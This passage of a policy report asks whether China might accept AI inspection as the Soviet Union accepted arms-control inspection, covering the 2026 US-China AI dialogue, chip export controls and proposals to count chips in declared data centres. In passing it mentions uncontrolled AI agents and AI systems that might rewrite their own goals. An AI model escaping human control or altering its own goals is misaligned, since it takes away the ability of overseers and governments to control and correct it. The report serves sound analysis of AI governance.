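Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, has done some of the most detailed work on whether international contact changed Chinese arms control policy. His 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation* distinguished learning, in which officials change their beliefs, from adaptation, in which they pursue the same aims with new tactics. He thought adaptation explained most of what China had done up to then, although he saw a small community of specialists forming.

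Johnston's book *Social States* (2008) made a stronger claim about the effects of contact. He argued that Chinese diplomats first copied the working habits of the forums they joined, then became sensitive to praise and criticism, and in some cases came to share their colleagues' views. His main example of sensitivity to criticism was the test ban. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave Chinese weapon designers at a disadvantage. Johnston found no reward or threat big enough to explain why China signed, and attributed the decision largely to its reluctance to be the state that blocked a popular treaty.

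Other scholars give more weight to power. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros argues that American pressure did much to produce China's controls on nuclear and missile exports, because Beijing wanted better relations with Washington. The test ban may also have been a smaller sacrifice for China than Johnston's argument requires, since Chinese weapons designers finished a last series of tests before China signed. The specialists who meet foreigners need their government's permission to do so, which makes it hard to know how much influence their views have.

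If Johnston is right, China might accept some inspection of AI to avoid being the only state that refuses. Other major powers would have to accept it first, and none has done so.

The scientific contacts were also fragile. From 1994 American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on arms control technology, and in 1998 they demonstrated ways of guarding and accounting for nuclear material at an institute near Beijing. The programme stopped mainly because of American fear of espionage, after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

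### The party's reading of Gorbachev

The Chinese Communist Party sees Gorbachev as the man who lost the Soviet state, which makes him an awkward example to recommend in Beijing. The best-known evidence is a speech Xi Jinping gave to officials in Guangdong in December 2012, weeks after he became party leader. He reportedly said that Soviet communists' convictions had wavered, that one quiet word from Gorbachev had been enough to dissolve a great party, and that "in the end nobody was a real man, nobody came out to resist."

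The party has not published those words. The journalist Gao Yu printed passages in January 2013, and the New York Times reported the next month on a summary circulating among officials. The reported words are probably close to what Xi said, because he made a similar argument in a speech of 5 January 2013 that the party journal Qiushi published in 2019. There he blames the Soviet collapse on a struggle over ideology. He says that Soviet communists had rejected their own history, including Lenin and Stalin, that party bodies had stopped functioning, and that the army was no longer under the party's leadership. The passage does not name Gorbachev.

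Neither version mentions arms control. On a narrow reading, the lesson is that a government must keep control of the party, the army and the official history, which it could do while letting foreign inspectors count its computer chips. David Shambaugh, who surveyed the party's internal research in *China's Communist Party* (2008), found that analysts blamed the Soviet collapse on economic stagnation and the burden of the arms race as well as on Gorbachev.

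But a Chinese official has little to gain from the narrow reading. Anyone who proposed opening secret sites to Americans would risk being compared to Gorbachev, and would have to explain why Gorbachev's concessions did not save the Soviet Union or, in the end, the ABM Treaty.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

The two governments give slightly different accounts of their talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to a 24 September statement by China's commerce ministry, the first dialogue had already taken place during trade talks in the United States. Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November.

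*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would convene by November. The Americans consider the November meeting the first, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Officials from both countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but little followed.

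Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead the dialogue. Bessent has said it could cover uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. In a speech on 10 November, he also said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to verification, but it is still well short of it, because the two sides can compare testing methods without letting each other check whether those methods are used.

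In mid-November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The officials may have met quietly, but no public account of the dialogue mentions inspection.

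Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

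The incident channel resembles the accident convention of 1986, which also required states to report accidents but gave no one the right to inspect. The channel is vaguer, because the two governments have not published a list of what to report. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in December that the two governments should first agree on what counts as an AI accident. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules would at least give inspectors something to check.

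### How the conditions compare

China is behind in chips. Bessent said in November that it was "probably many years behind", and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they can buy under American licences, because China was building its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In May he had told an interviewer that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026)). Bessent has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a country that is behind gains from an agreement that slows the leader. Such a country also has more weaknesses to hide, which gives it a reason to resist inspection.

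China has a weaker economic motive than Gorbachev had. Its growth has slowed, but the state is not running out of hard currency. Beijing wants Washington to stop adding restrictions on technology. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States again tightened controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thought China badly needed to stop this escalation. Washington could therefore offer access to chips in return for inspection, though the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

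Xi probably has firmer control over policy than Gorbachev did in 1986. He has dismissed many senior officers, including the commanders of the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some of those missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Similar military embarrassments made Gorbachev willing to tolerate foreign inspectors, but Xi has dealt with this one through the party's own investigators. It would also be easier for Xi than for an American president to order his country's AI companies to admit inspectors, since Chinese companies already have to register many of their models with the state.

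Senior Chinese scientists take the dangers of AI seriously. Andrew Yao, the country's most honoured computer scientist, has signed several joint statements with Western colleagues, including one in Venice in 2024 that called for research on verification. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. But people who worry about the risks may not support limits. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", though he accepted restrictions on systems that might rewrite their own goals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these scientists has the access to Xi that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

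### The case that China could turn

The Soviet concessions did not depend on political liberalisation. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty more than a year before the Soviet Union held its first contested national elections, in March 1989. The Politburo of a one-party state made the main decisions in secret. Putin's Russia later received American inspectors under New START for about nine years. Beijing could also accept inspections without changing its political system.

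China might even make a comparable turn for reasons of control. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it has good reason to fear software that nobody controls. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An incident like the attack on Hugging Face could lead China to make this a policy if it happened inside the country.

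The first agreement would probably have to look like the inspections China already accepts. An international body would make a fixed number of visits a year to data centres that each country had declared and count the chips there, and Washington would relax some export controls in return. Like the INF Treaty, this would fall far short of anywhere-anytime inspection.

### The case that it could not

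Counting chips might incriminate China, because inspectors could find American processors that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of export controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that US investigators already suspect such breaches. Inspectors would also learn which Chinese chips worked and roughly how many the country could make, which would help Washington decide which suppliers to restrict next. For Beijing, a data centre with smuggled chips would be more like the Soviet biological institutes than the missile bases. An amnesty for smuggled chips might solve part of the problem, but only the United States could grant it.

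Chinese officials also distrust the people calling for restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry treated Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script. Experts quoted in the state newspaper article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown share the aim of containing China. This is partly propaganda, but Amodei did ask Washington in the essay to keep powerful chips from China.

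The most serious obstacle at present may be that Washington is not insisting on inspection as it did in the 1980s, which leaves Beijing with no demand to accept. Trump has reportedly said that both leaders want regulations, but in Shenzhen he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The case against a turn is therefore stronger for now, though it would weaken considerably if an American government made inspection a condition of something China wanted.

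### Signs to watch

Another speech by Xi about human control would be weak evidence, as Gorbachev's statement of January 1986 was until his diplomats began to discuss numbers of visits. More useful signs would be ones that cost China something:

| Subject | A turn looks more likely if | A turn looks less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | It meets regularly and includes military and technical officials | It meets only around summits and trade talks |
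| Incident channel | China reports an embarrassing incident that others had not detected | China reports only what is already public |
| Access | Officials discuss numbers of visits, notice and the right to refuse | They offer guided tours |
| Chips | Beijing offers to declare its data centres in return for access to chips | It stops wanting American chips |
| Bad relations | Talks continue through new chip controls or arms sales to Taiwan | Beijing suspends them, as it did in July 2024 |
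| Experts | Chinese researchers publish ways to check Chinese data centres | They discuss only general principles |

Military contacts offer an early test. American and Chinese military working groups met twice in November, and the two governments are drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. A signed memorandum would show that the two militaries can agree on rules for dangerous situations, though it would not open any site to inspection.

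A refusal would not settle much either, since the Soviet delegates in Stockholm were still rejecting inspection five months before they accepted it.
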